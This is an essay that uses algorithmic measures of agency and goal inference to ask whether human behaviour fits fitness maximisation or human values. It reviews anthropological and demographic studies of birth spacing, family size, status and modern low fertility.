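The 61,000 bits in the table are possible only if the shortest program for Anna's policy is at least about that long, and it could be far longer. For a policy that starts at birth, the genome and the machinery that reads it limit the program's length, because everything Anna learns later reaches the policy as observations. A policy that starts when she is thirty also has to contain her memories. The program's length sets the same upper limit on the bits for both goals, and that limit is probably too high to decide between them.

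It is more useful to think of b(U) as roughly the length of the shortest policy that does as well as Anna on U. (Kosoy lists as an open problem whether measures of agency based on these two quantities always agree to within a constant.) We can look for a short policy by starting with Anna's and removing everything that makes no difference to U. A policy that has to match Anna on her values must keep her taste in music, but not the hand she stirs tea with. If it only has to match her fitness, it can drop her taste in music too, unless that taste helped her find a husband. The difference b(values) − b(fitness) is roughly how much more of Anna's mind a policy needs to match her on her values than to match her fitness.

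If Anna serves a goal badly, a cruder replacement can match her, so b(U) falls. Repeating a behaviour adds little. Suppose it takes 100 bits to add "play the violin in the evening instead of chess" to a rival policy. Anna's preference for the violin then adds at most about 100 performance bits to her values, whether she plays for a week or for fifty years.

### The ceiling set by a perfect planner

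The shortest replacement might not resemble Anna at all. It could be a program that contains a description of U, a set of beliefs ζ and an instruction to consider every possible plan and carry out the one with the highest expected U. Its length is K(U) + K(ζ) + c, where c is the length of the planning instruction. If ξ charges only for length, the program can use as much computing as it likes. With good enough beliefs it would do at least as well on U as Anna does, so

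b(U) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c.

Subtracting K(U) from both sides gives

S(U) ≤ K(ζ) + c.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how long the goal is. A longer goal can have more performance bits, but the maximum rises only by the number of bits added to the goal's length. An empty goal scores zero, so every goal that fits Anna better than an empty one scores between zero and K(ζ) + c. Kosoy pointed out that a description of the best policy for U and ζ is only a constant longer than descriptions of U and ζ. The consequence for fitness and human values follows from her definitions, though she doesn't state it.

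Using the lengths in the table, if the beliefs and the planning instruction take 5,000 bits, Anna can earn at most 7,000 performance bits on fitness and 17,000 on her values. Neither goal can then score above 5,000, and the table's performance figures are impossible because they require beliefs and a planning instruction totalling at least 49,000 bits. Beliefs could take that many bits, because a planner that starts with no knowledge might walk off a cliff before learning that falls are fatal, whereas Anna was born with some evolved help. This kind of knowledge is useful for both goals, so it raises the maximum performance on both.

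A lead of 5,000 bits would still mean enormous odds. But it is small compared with the uncertainty about how long the descriptions are.

Unlimited computing may also put complex goals at a disadvantage. Anna gets tired, makes mistakes and runs out of time, so a planner with unlimited computing and only a 3,000-bit sketch of her values might satisfy the full 12,000-bit version better than she does. If beliefs and planning again take 5,000 bits, that planner takes 8,000 bits in total, so Anna gets at most 8,000 performance bits on her values. Subtracting the 12,000 bits for the values themselves leaves a score of at most −4,000, which is worse than an empty goal's. The sketch might fail, though, if it left out something Anna cares about and the planner sacrificed it. No one knows how short a sketch could be without this happening.

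A similar limit appears in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. One describes the system as an agent with a goal, and the other as a device that maps inputs directly to outputs. If computation carries no penalty, a device description can include an interpreter that runs any agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description.

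The problem also affects Kosoy's later measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It is defined as

ADAM(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

Here M is a programming language that determines the agent's beliefs, since the agent considers environments with short programs in M likely. The minimum is taken over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on U according to those beliefs. No program can compute these beliefs exactly, so a perfect planner that holds them isn't a computable policy, and an ideal agent can have an infinite score.

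A commenter objected that computable approximations to the perfect planner are very capable and have short descriptions. The commenter thought it plausible, but did not prove, that an approximation performs better when it gets more computing steps, and a short expression can specify an immense number of steps. For example, the Ackermann function's value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. If more steps do help, an explicit optimiser with that many would be extraordinarily powerful, but ADAM would give it a low score because its program is short. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and therefore expects this version of ADAM to be only a toy model. A realistic version would penalise the use of computation.

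Humans are finite, so a short optimiser of this sort would presumably outperform Anna at both fitness and her own values, and she would therefore not score highly on either.

### Putting a price on computation

Kosoy's first version of goal-directed intelligence penalises a policy for its running time and memory use as well as its program length. It also penalises the time and memory needed to prepare the policy beforehand, which is comparable to training. Each quantity has its own weight, and she takes the logarithms of the times before adding everything up. If each doubling of the time adds one bit, trying every string of n bits adds about as much to the penalty as writing n bits into the program, so a planner gains nothing by searching blindly for a policy instead of containing it.

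Ordinary thinking stays cheap under this scheme. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second for eighty years, it performs about 2^81 in total, which costs 81 bits at the same price. An exhaustive search through plans with 100,000 two-way choices would cost about 100,000 bits. (The figure for the brain is a rough guess, and a separate price on memory could add a good deal more.)

The number of bits added for each doubling of computation can matter a great deal. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a long list of numerical weights, but its goal of winning at Go is very simple to state. If computation adds no bits, a short program that searches every possible game can match the network, so the network gets few performance bits for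 winning. A game of 150 moves with 250 options at each move has about 2^1,195 possible courses. Searching them all adds only about 1,200 bits to the search program's total at one bit per doubling, but about 60,000 at fifty bits per doubling, even though the network is equally good at Go in each case.

When computation counts as well as program length, b(U) measures how much of the two together is needed to match Anna at U. Matching her fitness means finding food, judging whom to trust, attracting a partner and bringing up children without exhaustive search. Evolved instincts and a learning brain do this efficiently. A perfect planner no longer limits b(U) to a low value, so Anna could earn tens of thousands of bits on each goal, as in the table. But counting computation doesn't automatically favour one goal, because a rival also needs practical skill to match her on her values.

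Kosoy applies the same penalties to the program for the goal. This probably changes the comparison less. A program that simulates Anna's brain to find out what she values may run for a long time, but the penalty for that time is small because it is logarithmic.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a different remedy, called the speed prior, which penalises device descriptions that take a long time to run. But their agent descriptions still incur no penalty for planning, so everything may begin to look like an agent. One remedy they suggest for this is to count the length of an agent's goal twice. They designed this for comparing agents with devices, but applying it to the first two rows of the table shows how sensitive the result is. Fitness would score 46,000 and Anna's values 34,000, so fitness's lead would grow from 2,000 bits to 12,000.

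### Scoring each decision separately

Most methods of goal inference don't compare a person's whole policy with random rivals. They ask how probable each observed choice would be if the person had a particular goal, and multiply the probabilities together. With a simplicity prior, the logarithm of a goal's probability is then

−K(U) + the sum of log2 Pr[choice | U] over all observed choices,

plus a constant that is the same for every goal. K(U) is subtracted once, while the sum gets another term with every choice.

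Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, which is the reward it would bring if the person acted ideally afterwards. A parameter sets how confident the observer is that the person chooses well. They don't use a prior based on description length, but their method accepts other priors. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action most of the time and otherwise makes a random mistake. They average over all possible error rates and suggest a simplicity prior over goals.

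MacDermott and colleagues also use an exponential rule, adjusted to fit the agent's competence, and measure how much better it predicts the agent's decisions than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. Each decision provides 1 bit of evidence if the mouse always goes towards the cheese, and about 0.28 bits if it does so 80 per cent of the time. They add up the evidence over all the decisions, so a larger decision problem allows a higher total. Their measure has no penalty for complex goals, although they mention one as an alternative. It also rates the worst possible policy for a goal as highly goal-directed towards that goal, whereas Kosoy's rule would give that policy no performance bits.

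Long, imperfect behaviour can therefore provide more evidence than a short, perfect performance. Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons and calculated whether an agent seeking a balloon or a simple reactive device explained its path better. A direct route to the magenta balloon favoured the agent by about 10 bits. A route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it favoured the agent by about 17 bits. The researchers explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours.

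### When more data reverses the verdict

Suppose again that Anna's values take 10,000 bits more to describe than fitness. On most evenings she chooses between the violin and chess, and the choice has no effect on her fitness. A model of Anna as a fitness maximiser gives each option a probability of one half. A model based on her values gives the violin 90 per cent, which matches how often she plays it. Each evening then favours her values over fitness by about 0.53 bits on average. After 20,000 evenings, or roughly 55 years, this preference alone has contributed about 10,600 bits, which is more than the 10,000 extra bits needed to describe her values.

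Kosoy's rule gives a different result with a simplicity-weighted ξ, because a rival policy can encode the whole preference in about 100 bits. Watching more evenings helps an observer learn Anna's policy, but it doesn't keep adding performance bits to a policy the observer already knows.

Anna makes many other choices. If her values predict them better than fitness by an average of 0.1 bits per choice, and she makes 100 choices a day, her values gain 10 bits a day and overcome a 10,000-bit disadvantage in less than three years. A disadvantage of 1,000,000 bits would take about 274 years. An observer could speed this up by pooling evidence from people who share her values. Ramachandran and Amir list the use of evidence from several experts as an advantage of their method. With 300 people, the same evidence would accumulate in less than a year, though any differences between their values would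 need extra description. If fitness predicted the choices better, more data would increase its lead.

MacDermott and colleagues proved in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through certain nearer outcomes, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer ones. Anna presumably affects the spread of her genes through things like food, safety, partners and the care of her children. If these cover every route, some utility function over them predicts her behaviour at least as well as any utility function over the spread of her genes. With enough data, a prediction-based method would then have no reason to prefer fitness except its simplicity. The theorem doesn't show that the utility function over nearer outcomes is short, or that it matches Anna's values.

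Degenerate goals also gain as evidence accumulates, as they do under Kosoy's rule when ξ is uniform. A billion-bit copy of Anna's brain that predicts her movements 10 bits a second better than her values do would overtake them in a little over three years. Ramachandran and Amir define rewards over states of the world alone, partly to avoid overfitting. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer measure goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the agent's actions, but they acknowledge that the result depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses.

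A fixed description of someone's values can also go out of date. In another of the balloon experiments, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The reactive device explained this path better than an agent with one fixed goal, by about 40 bits. An agent that could switch goals explained it better than the device, by about 49 bits. Spreading her genes remains the same goal throughout Anna's life, but what she cares about may change between the ages of twenty and fifty. A per-decision method should therefore allow her values to change, and count the bits needed to describe the changes, before it compares those values with fitness.

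Scoring each decision separately can also exaggerate the evidence from a repeated mistake. Suppose Anna smokes 100,000 cigarettes because she falsely believes that smoking is harmless. If the method's model of her leaves out that belief, it treats the cigarettes as 100,000 independent signs that she values smoking for its own sake. Kosoy's rule treats them as one regularity, which a rival policy can copy using few bits. Similarly, a method that scores each decision could count thousands of separate choices to use contraception as evidence against fitness being Anna's goal. Under Kosoy's rule, the habit takes few bits to copy, so it is strong evidence against that goal only if having fewer children makes Anna's fitness much easier for simple policies to match.

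## Did people before modern contraception behave as if maximising fitness?

For most of human history there was no reliable contraception, so a woman who wanted sex could expect children, and a man whose wealth attracted several wives could expect many. Someone who cared only about food, sex, status and the health of their children might have spread their genes about as well as someone who cared only about spreading them. If goal inference ever concludes that people pursue fitness rather than human values, it should do so for people in these conditions.

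Biologists have argued that natural selection produces organisms that act as if they maximise inclusive fitness, and anthropologists have tested versions of this claim by counting people's children.

### The argument from natural selection

Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, links the mathematics of changing gene frequencies to the mathematics of an ideal decision-maker, who starts with correct beliefs about the odds, updates them properly and picks the action with the highest average payoff. Grafen shows that if a population reaches a state in which no feasible mutation can spread, each member acts as that decision-maker would with inclusive fitness as the payoff.

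The proof needs strong assumptions. Help from different individuals has to be additive, meaning that two helpers together achieve exactly the sum of what each would achieve alone. The value of an action can't depend on how common the action is, or on how well the recipient can use the help. Everyone also has to face the same set of problems. Grafen accepts that additivity is not realistic in general.

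*Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) works out what happens when payoffs aren't additive. In its model, organisms meet in pairs, and each either helps its partner or doesn't. An organism's inclusive fitness is its own payoff plus relatedness times its partner's payoff.

The theory can fail, as in this invented example, where relatedness is 1/2 and payoffs are in tenths of an offspring. A helper loses 6 and her partner gains 4, and if both help, each gains another 3. Two helpers therefore get 1 each, for an inclusive fitness of 1.5. If one of them stopped helping, she would get 4 and her partner would get −6, for an inclusive fitness of 1. An inclusive fitness maximiser would therefore keep helping, but natural selection eliminates the helpers. Even when almost everyone helps, only about half of non-helpers' partners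 are helpers, because relatives tend to share the trait, but non-helpers still average 2 while helpers average 1.

Organisms in this game do act as if maximising a different quantity, which Grafen proposed in 1979. It is a weighted average of what an organism would get if its partner copied its choice, with weight r (relatedness), and what it gets given its partner's actual choice, with weight 1 − r. A helper among helpers scores 1 on this measure and would score 2 if it stopped helping, so the measure favours stopping, as selection does.

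Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, shows that this substitute works for every symmetric game between two players with two options each, and argues that it fails in a game with three options. His counterexample is weaker than he suggests, because his own formulas imply that once nearly everyone has adopted the most cooperative option, it does better than the others at every degree of relatedness, as the rational analysis also predicts. But he is right that nobody has a general method for finding the quantity that organisms appear to maximise.

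Defenders of inclusive fitness mostly treat it as an approximation. Biologists widely agree that the theory works when a mutation changes behaviour only slightly, so that its effects are nearly additive. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* goes further and argues that organisms do maximise a function that follows Hamilton's wording if they can also choose at random between strategies. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* accepts that a fully general proof is technically difficult but keeps the concept as a framework for research.

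Goal inference tolerates mistakes, so an approximate fit could be enough. A more serious difficulty is that Grafen compares an organism with feasible mutants, whereas performance bits compare it with policies drawn from ξ. A person could do better than every feasible mutant and still do worse than many simple policies that no mutation would produce.

### Did families have the size that left most survivors?

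The ornithologist David Lack predicted that birds lay the number of eggs from which they can raise the most young. He tested this by moving hatchlings between nests. If he was right, unaltered broods should have produced more survivors than enlarged or reduced ones. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, report that later experiments gave mixed results. Enlarged broods often produced the most survivors. In kestrels, however, parents with enlarged broods were more likely to die before they could breed again, so they lost fitness overall.

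Researchers can't move human babies between families at random, so they compare existing families. The best-known early study concerns the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, whose women typically had about four years between births. Mothers gathered food on foot and had to carry it home along with their youngest child. With a shorter interval, they would have had two small children to carry. In 1986, Nicholas Blurton Jones found that child mortality was much higher when intervals were short, and concluded that intervals of about four years left the most surviving children.

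Later work weakened this conclusion. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that studies of hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung, have found no sign that children are less likely to survive when their mother has more births over her lifetime. Henry Harpending argued that infertility contributed to low birth rates among foragers. If so, some of the long intervals were involuntary and don't show that anyone was spacing births well.

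In 1996, Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado published a similar test among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay. They adjusted for the mother's age and weight and for the early death of the previous infant. Shorter birth intervals again went with more deaths, but the effect was so weak that Ache women should have had more surviving children with much shorter intervals than they actually had. Hill and Hurtado suggested that short intervals must have other disadvantages.

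*Inter-birth intervals* (Blurton Jones, 2016) quotes reasons that the Ache and the !Kung gave for spacing births. One Ache woman heard the warning "You won't have enough milk for the older one". According to a !Kung saying, a woman who has one baby after another "has a permanent backache". These reasons concern a particular child and the mother's comfort, though acting on them could also increase the number of children who survive.

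The strongest evidence that people maximised fitness comes from the Dogon, farmers in Mali. In 2002, Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie estimated that women who had 10 or 11 births had the most surviving children, about four. They found that 83 per cent of women had between 7 and 13 births, and that the expected number of survivors across that range was statistically indistinguishable from the peak. Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, describe this as the only study they know of to conclude that people had the number of births that left the most survivors. They note that its sample was fairly small but praise its design, which followed families over time instead of relying on mothers' memories.

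In *Cooperation and competition in a cliff-dwelling people*, Strassmann (2011) followed the growth and survival of 1,700 Dogon children and found that siblings competed for resources instead of helping one another. Each additional child in a family raised the odds of a child's death by 26 per cent. In most other populations, extra births seem to have done less harm.

The Dogon result is also weaker evidence about goals than the 83 per cent figure suggests. If 7 births and 13 births leave about the same number of survivors, a woman can do well without judging her family size very precisely. Many rival policies would give results in the same range, so her choice provides few performance bits.

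### What more births would have achieved

Lawson and colleagues ran a much larger test, using surveys from 2003 to 2008 that covered 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers in 27 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. After adjusting for the mother's height, education, wealth and other circumstances, they found that each additional birth reduced the odds that any given child would reach the age of five by 14 per cent. The reduction ranged from 11 per cent in Chad to 19 per cent in Lesotho.

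Even with a reduction of this size, larger families still have more surviving children. On average, 5.9 children reached age five for each one who died younger. The table is based on the assumptions that the children of a mother with five births have these average odds of survival and that each further birth lowers the odds by 14 per cent.

| Births | Chance that each child reaches five | Expected survivors | Expected deaths |
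|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 79% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 74% | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 57% | 8.5 | 6.5 |

On these assumptions, 15 births leave the most survivors. Lawson and colleagues' own model of Mali, the country with the highest child mortality, puts the optimum at about 14 births for tall, educated, wealthy women in towns and about 19 for short, uneducated, poor women in the countryside. Average fertility across the 27 countries ranged from 3.3 to 7.3 births per woman, and populations without modern economies rarely average more than eight births.

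The estimate has several weaknesses. Fewer than 5 per cent of the mothers had more than 10 births, so the optimum depends on extending the trend beyond most of the data. Some of the women also used modern contraception, as did about 18 per cent of married women in the region. The researchers couldn't fully separate cause from effect, because parents who lose a child may have another to replace it. When they excluded the effect of later births, the reduction in the odds fell to 10 per cent. But if replacement explains part of the link between large families and deaths, extra births do less harm than assumed in the table, and people were even further below the optimum.

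Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder find the same pattern in their review of farming and historical populations. Large families generally lost a higher proportion of their children, but only one study found that the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with slightly smaller families. Wealth could hide some of the harm to child survival, since a rich family can afford both more children and better care. Lawson and colleagues found little sign of this in their African data, where adjusting for the mother's circumstances slightly reduced the estimated harm from an extra birth.

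Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think the main limit on how many children women had was the energy available for pregnancy. Undernutrition, heavy work and prolonged breastfeeding all make conception less likely, which protects a mother from a pregnancy that could kill her and endanger the children she already has. They attribute this mostly to the body's automatic responses rather than to calculation about future births.

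This matters for goal inference because the rule compares a woman's policy with others that take over the same controls. If she can't control her ovulation, a random policy acting through her body would be working with the same ovaries. She then gets no performance bits for how her ovaries respond to hunger, and loses none for failing to have 15 children. But if she could have had several more children by weaning each one earlier, she did worse on fitness than she might have, and a cruder policy could match her. For example, a policy that had 10 children instead of 6 could make some fatal mistakes in caring for them and still leave as many survivors.

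### Do smaller families have more grandchildren?

Counting the children who survive to age five could miss an advantage of small families. If children with fewer siblings grow up to have more children of their own, a couple might maximise their number of grandchildren by having fewer children.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report evidence for this kind of competition only where families pass on property. Among East African herders, a man with more brothers had fewer children, because families needed livestock for their sons' marriages. Having more sisters did not harm a woman and sometimes helped her. In rural Ethiopia, Gibson and Gurmu compared families who inherited land with families who received it from the government under a land reform. Where men inherited land, those with more older brothers had smaller farms and lower reproductive success, but siblings made little difference where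 the government had redistributed it.

In foraging societies, which have little property to divide, siblings may even be an advantage. Draper and Hames found that !Kung with more siblings tended to have more children, and suggested that siblings helped with food, childcare, access to territory and political disputes. Parents who had fewer children would then have had fewer grandchildren, both because there were fewer children to have them and because each child had fewer siblings to help.

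In mathematical models, limiting births could maximise fitness in societies where inheritance is important. But parents in these societies usually kept having children and favoured some of them, for example by leaving the land to the eldest son. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder explain this by the risk that any particular heir would die or prove unsuitable. Having several possible heirs is a reasonable strategy for spreading genes, and also for a parent who wants the family farm to survive.

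### Status and reproduction

The anthropologist William Irons proposed in 1979 that people in a society usually regard as success whatever makes reproductive success likely. He tested the idea among the Yomut, a Turkmen people in northern Iran, by comparing the richer half of the population with the poorer half. The richer half had more children and lived longer. The difference in fertility was greater for men, because rich men could marry earlier, remarry sooner and take more than one wife.

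Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found a similar pattern among the Kipsigis, farmers and herders in Kenya, where richer men had more wives and more surviving children. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi later combined 288 results in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (2016). Their measures of status included wealth, political influence, hunting skill and physical strength. The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, and it didn't differ significantly between foraging societies and others.

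A correlation of 0.19 means that status accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in men's reproductive success. That could be enough for natural selection to favour a desire for status, since small advantages add up over many generations. It is much weaker evidence that any particular man used his status to maximise his fitness.

These studies also compare different men, whereas goal inference compares the policies open to one man. Suppose a Yomut herder had 100 sheep and enjoyed being richer than his neighbours. He might have had more children than his neighbours but still kept 30 sheep that could have paid for another marriage. To tell whether he was pursuing fitness or wealth, we would need to know what he did when the two conflicted.

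### The argument over adaptation execution

Irons and other self-described Darwinian anthropologists expected people's behaviour to increase their reproductive success, at least in conditions like those in which humans evolved. They tested this by counting offspring. Donald Symons argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s that such counts were the wrong evidence. An adaptation is a feature that past selection shaped for some function, and whether people with more of it have more children today doesn't tell us what that function was or how the feature works.

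John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued similarly in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited and don't pursue fitness as a general goal. For example, a mother nurses her toddler because he cries and she wants to comfort him. Frequent nursing suppresses ovulation, so she can end up with well-spaced children without thinking about spacing or how many descendants she will have.

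Darwinian anthropologists can reply that their claim was about how people behave, not about whether they have fitness in mind. They could point out that people adjust their behaviour to circumstances. Ethiopian brothers, for example, competed where land was inherited but not where the government had distributed it. If behaviour keeps tracking fitness as conditions change, describing people as fitness maximisers is a useful summary, whatever their motives.

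I think Symons, Tooby and Cosmides are right about psychology, but for goal inference their position helps fitness as much as it hurts it.

If inherited adaptations reliably led people to do what a fitness maximiser would have done, those people performed well on fitness, and the rule credits performance whether or not anyone intended it. But if Kosoy is right that part of a person's inner life counts as behaviour, the Ache warning about milk would be evidence for a goal that concerns the older child.

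### What this does to the score

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a Dogon mother's values take 10,000 more bits to describe than fitness does, and that she earns 2,000 more performance bits on her values than on fitness. Fitness then scores higher by 8,000 bits. If the program can point to her brain instead of writing her values out, and this reduces the difference in length to 1,000 bits, her values score higher by 1,000 bits. When a person serves both goals about equally well, the result depends almost entirely on which goal is shorter to describe, and that is probably fitness if the program has to write her values out.

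The rule also measures her results in her actual surroundings. She might have been willing to use contraceptives, but that willingness did not reduce her fitness if nobody offered her any. The Dogon provide an unusual check on whether people would use contraceptives if offered them. Strassmann reports that an American aid agency made condoms and cheap hormonal contraceptives available in 2010, and that rural people showed no demand for them. The most common number of births per woman was 10. These people valued large families, so the two goals still led to the same behaviour when contraception arrived.

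However, the field studies record only births, deaths, marriages and property, where human values and fitness are most likely to agree. People without contraceptives also sang, joked, worshipped and mourned their friends. A rival policy would have to reproduce much of this to match a Dogon mother on her values, but to match her on fitness it could leave out whatever had no effect on her descendants. Some of it surely had an effect, since a good singer or a loyal friend may find allies and a better husband. Nobody has measured how much of it did, so the 2,000 extra bits she is assumed to earn on her values could be far too few.

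The number of children who die also distinguishes the two goals. In the table of expected survivors, going from 10 births to 15 adds about one survivor and four deaths. A fitness maximiser would accept that exchange if it had no other drawbacks. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder note that evolutionary theory predicts people will sacrifice their own well-being, and that of any one child, whenever further reproduction increases fitness. A mother who stops at 10 births to avoid burying four more children gives up some fitness for the sake of her values.

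### Infanticide, celibacy and adoption

Infanticide can increase the number of a mother's children who survive, even though it seems to be a clear case of behaviour that reduces fitness. Suppose her older child has an 80 per cent chance of growing up. If she also keeps a newborn, the older child's chance falls to 30 per cent and the newborn's is 40 per cent, so she can expect 0.7 survivors instead of 0.8. Nancy Howell's study of the !Kung recorded infanticide in about 1 per cent of births. The mothers said they wanted to protect the children they already had and to avoid raising babies who were almost certain to die. Those aims are consistent both with maximising fitness and with caring about one's children. If the mother in this example kept the newborn because she couldn't bear to kill it, that would be evidence that she was acting on her own values rather than maximising fitness.

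Celibate people have no children of their own. The usual fitness explanation is that they make up for this by helping their brothers and sisters raise at least two extra children for each one they forgo. Families with property may also gain because a son who never marries doesn't divide the land.

Alberto Micheletti and colleagues tested this explanation in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022), a study of Buddhist farmers and herders in western China, where parents sometimes sent a son to a monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had more children, and grandparents with a monk for a son had more grandchildren. But in their model, selection favoured celibacy only when the parents made the decision. Sending a son away could therefore increase the parents' fitness while reducing the son's inclusive fitness. If he stayed in the monastery because he valued a religious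 life, human values would explain his behaviour better than fitness maximisation would, even though either could explain his parents' behaviour.

Adoption was common in parts of Oceania, and the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins used it in the 1970s as evidence against genetic explanations of kinship. Joan Silk replied in 1980 that most adopters there had taken in close relatives, as inclusive fitness theory would predict. Adopting a niece can spread a person's genes if it improves her chances of surviving and having children. Adopting a stranger's child can do so only indirectly, for instance if the child's work helps the adopters' own children or other relatives. A couple with no relatives to help would gain no fitness from raising a stranger's child, but they might still gain much of what they cared about.

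## How far do people in modern societies fall short of maximum fitness?

The Dogon women who had 10 or 11 births came about as close to maximum fitness as anyone anthropologists have studied. Women in most countries today have far fewer children, although they could raise a larger share to adulthood. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) gives these estimates for 2024.

| Country | Births per woman |
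|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.73 |
| Singapore | 0.95 |
| China | 1.01 |
| Italy | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1.22 |
| United States | 1.62 |
| World | 2.25 |
| Chad | 6.03 |

Each figure is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years at that year's birth rates. The figure can dip temporarily when women postpone having children, and some researchers expected them to catch up later. The United Nations now considers it almost certain that long periods of very low rates lead to women having fewer children over their lifetimes.

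A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, so at South Korea's rate each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. More than two thirds of the world's people live in countries where the rate is below 2.1. In the 1950s and 1960s, the world average was about five births per woman.

Even these estimates may be too high. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, a 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts Colombia's fertility rate for 2025 at 1.01 and Thailand's at 0.87. The UN estimates for 2024 were 1.63 and 1.20.

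Some of the shortfall is involuntary. The United Nations reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want and to remain childless more often than they intended. But they also want few children. Tomáš Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan found in 2014 that two was still the usual ideal in Europe. Worldwide, roughly half of all women of reproductive age use contraception.

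Populations that don't limit births show how much larger families could be. The Hutterites, a Christian farming community in North America, rejected contraception and had good food and medical care. Their population grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported in 1953 that married Hutterite women had about ten children by the end of their fertile years. At the 2024 fertility rate, an American woman would have about a sixth as many.

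Low child mortality makes the shortfall larger, because an extra birth now does little to reduce the other children's chances of survival. At the African survival odds used earlier, going from 10 births to 15 added about one survivor and four deaths. Where more than 99 per cent of children reach the age of five, the same five births would add nearly five survivors. The number of births that maximises fitness has therefore risen towards the physical limit, while the number women actually have has fallen.

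Parents who want a few living children would behave this way. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finnish mothers, found that the risk of raising no child to adulthood stayed low as families shrank. If one child in four dies, a mother of four has a 1 in 256 chance of losing them all. If one in a hundred dies, a mother of two has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A mother who stops at two because she feels safe is good at avoiding childlessness but is not maximising fitness.

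### Do smaller families leave more descendants later?

The best argument that small families maximise fitness is again that children with fewer siblings may leave more descendants. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder explain why this seems more plausible in modern economies, where children no longer earn their keep, relatives live too far away to help much, and good jobs require years of expensive education. Parents therefore have more to gain from concentrating their resources on a few children.

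But the defence works only if the advantage is very large. If a couple has two children and each of them has two, the couple has four grandchildren. A couple with three children would have fewer than four grandchildren only if those children averaged fewer than 1.33 each, a drop of more than a third. An only child would need to have more than four children to give their parents more grandchildren than the couple with two.

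Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested the idea on 7,107 men interviewed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. Men from larger families had less education and lower incomes, as the defence predicts. But men with more children also had more grandchildren, and the researchers found no intermediate family size that maximised the number of grandchildren.

Kaplan's team described its sample as representative, but Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, considered it opportunistic. They instead used hospital records and Swedish population registers. Their sample was 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, whose descendants they traced up to 2009.

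To estimate each person's fitness, the researchers multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have by the descendant's relatedness to that person. A great-grandchild (relatedness 1/8) who can expect 1.6 more children adds 0.2. This measure leaves out help given to siblings and other relatives, so it covers only part of inclusive fitness.

Small families brought social advantages. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The benefits were greatest in families that already had high status, and some lasted for generations. But after the first generation, coming from a small family gave no advantage in survival, marriage or number of children.

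The researchers also looked for a family size that maximised descendants and found none. The number of great-grandchildren and the estimate of long-term fitness both rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, even in the largest families. People had only 1.7 children on average, or 2.3 among those who had any. These averages imply that about a quarter of people, including some who died young, had none.

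This comparison could hide some of the harm done by extra births, because people who are healthy and fond of children may have more of them and pass on both qualities. But to hide a true optimum of two children, this effect would have to offset, in families of three, a drop of at least a third in each child's own family size, and a larger drop in bigger families.

The advantages could also lead to more descendants after 2009, but this is unlikely because they were shrinking with each generation. Family size explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the children of the first couples in the study and 0.3 per cent among their great-grandchildren.

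Evidence from other times and places is more mixed. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008), Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa found a trade-off between the number of children and their later success among Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when many families were short of resources. Robert Lynch's 2016 study, cited in a thesis by Pehlivanoglu (2022), found that children from larger families in Iceland had shorter lives and lower fitness. But larger families can still produce more grandchildren despite such a trade-off. If having a third child means that each child goes on to have 10 per cent fewer children, three children still produce 35 per cent more grandchildren than two.

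Kaplan has instead proposed that small families result from evolved motives that no longer serve fitness well. People seek wealth and status for themselves and their children because these used to lead to more surviving descendants. In modern labour markets, people can compete for wealth and status almost without limit, so parents keep investing in schooling when another child would do more for their fitness. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) conclude that people now have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise fitness.

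### Do richer people have more children?

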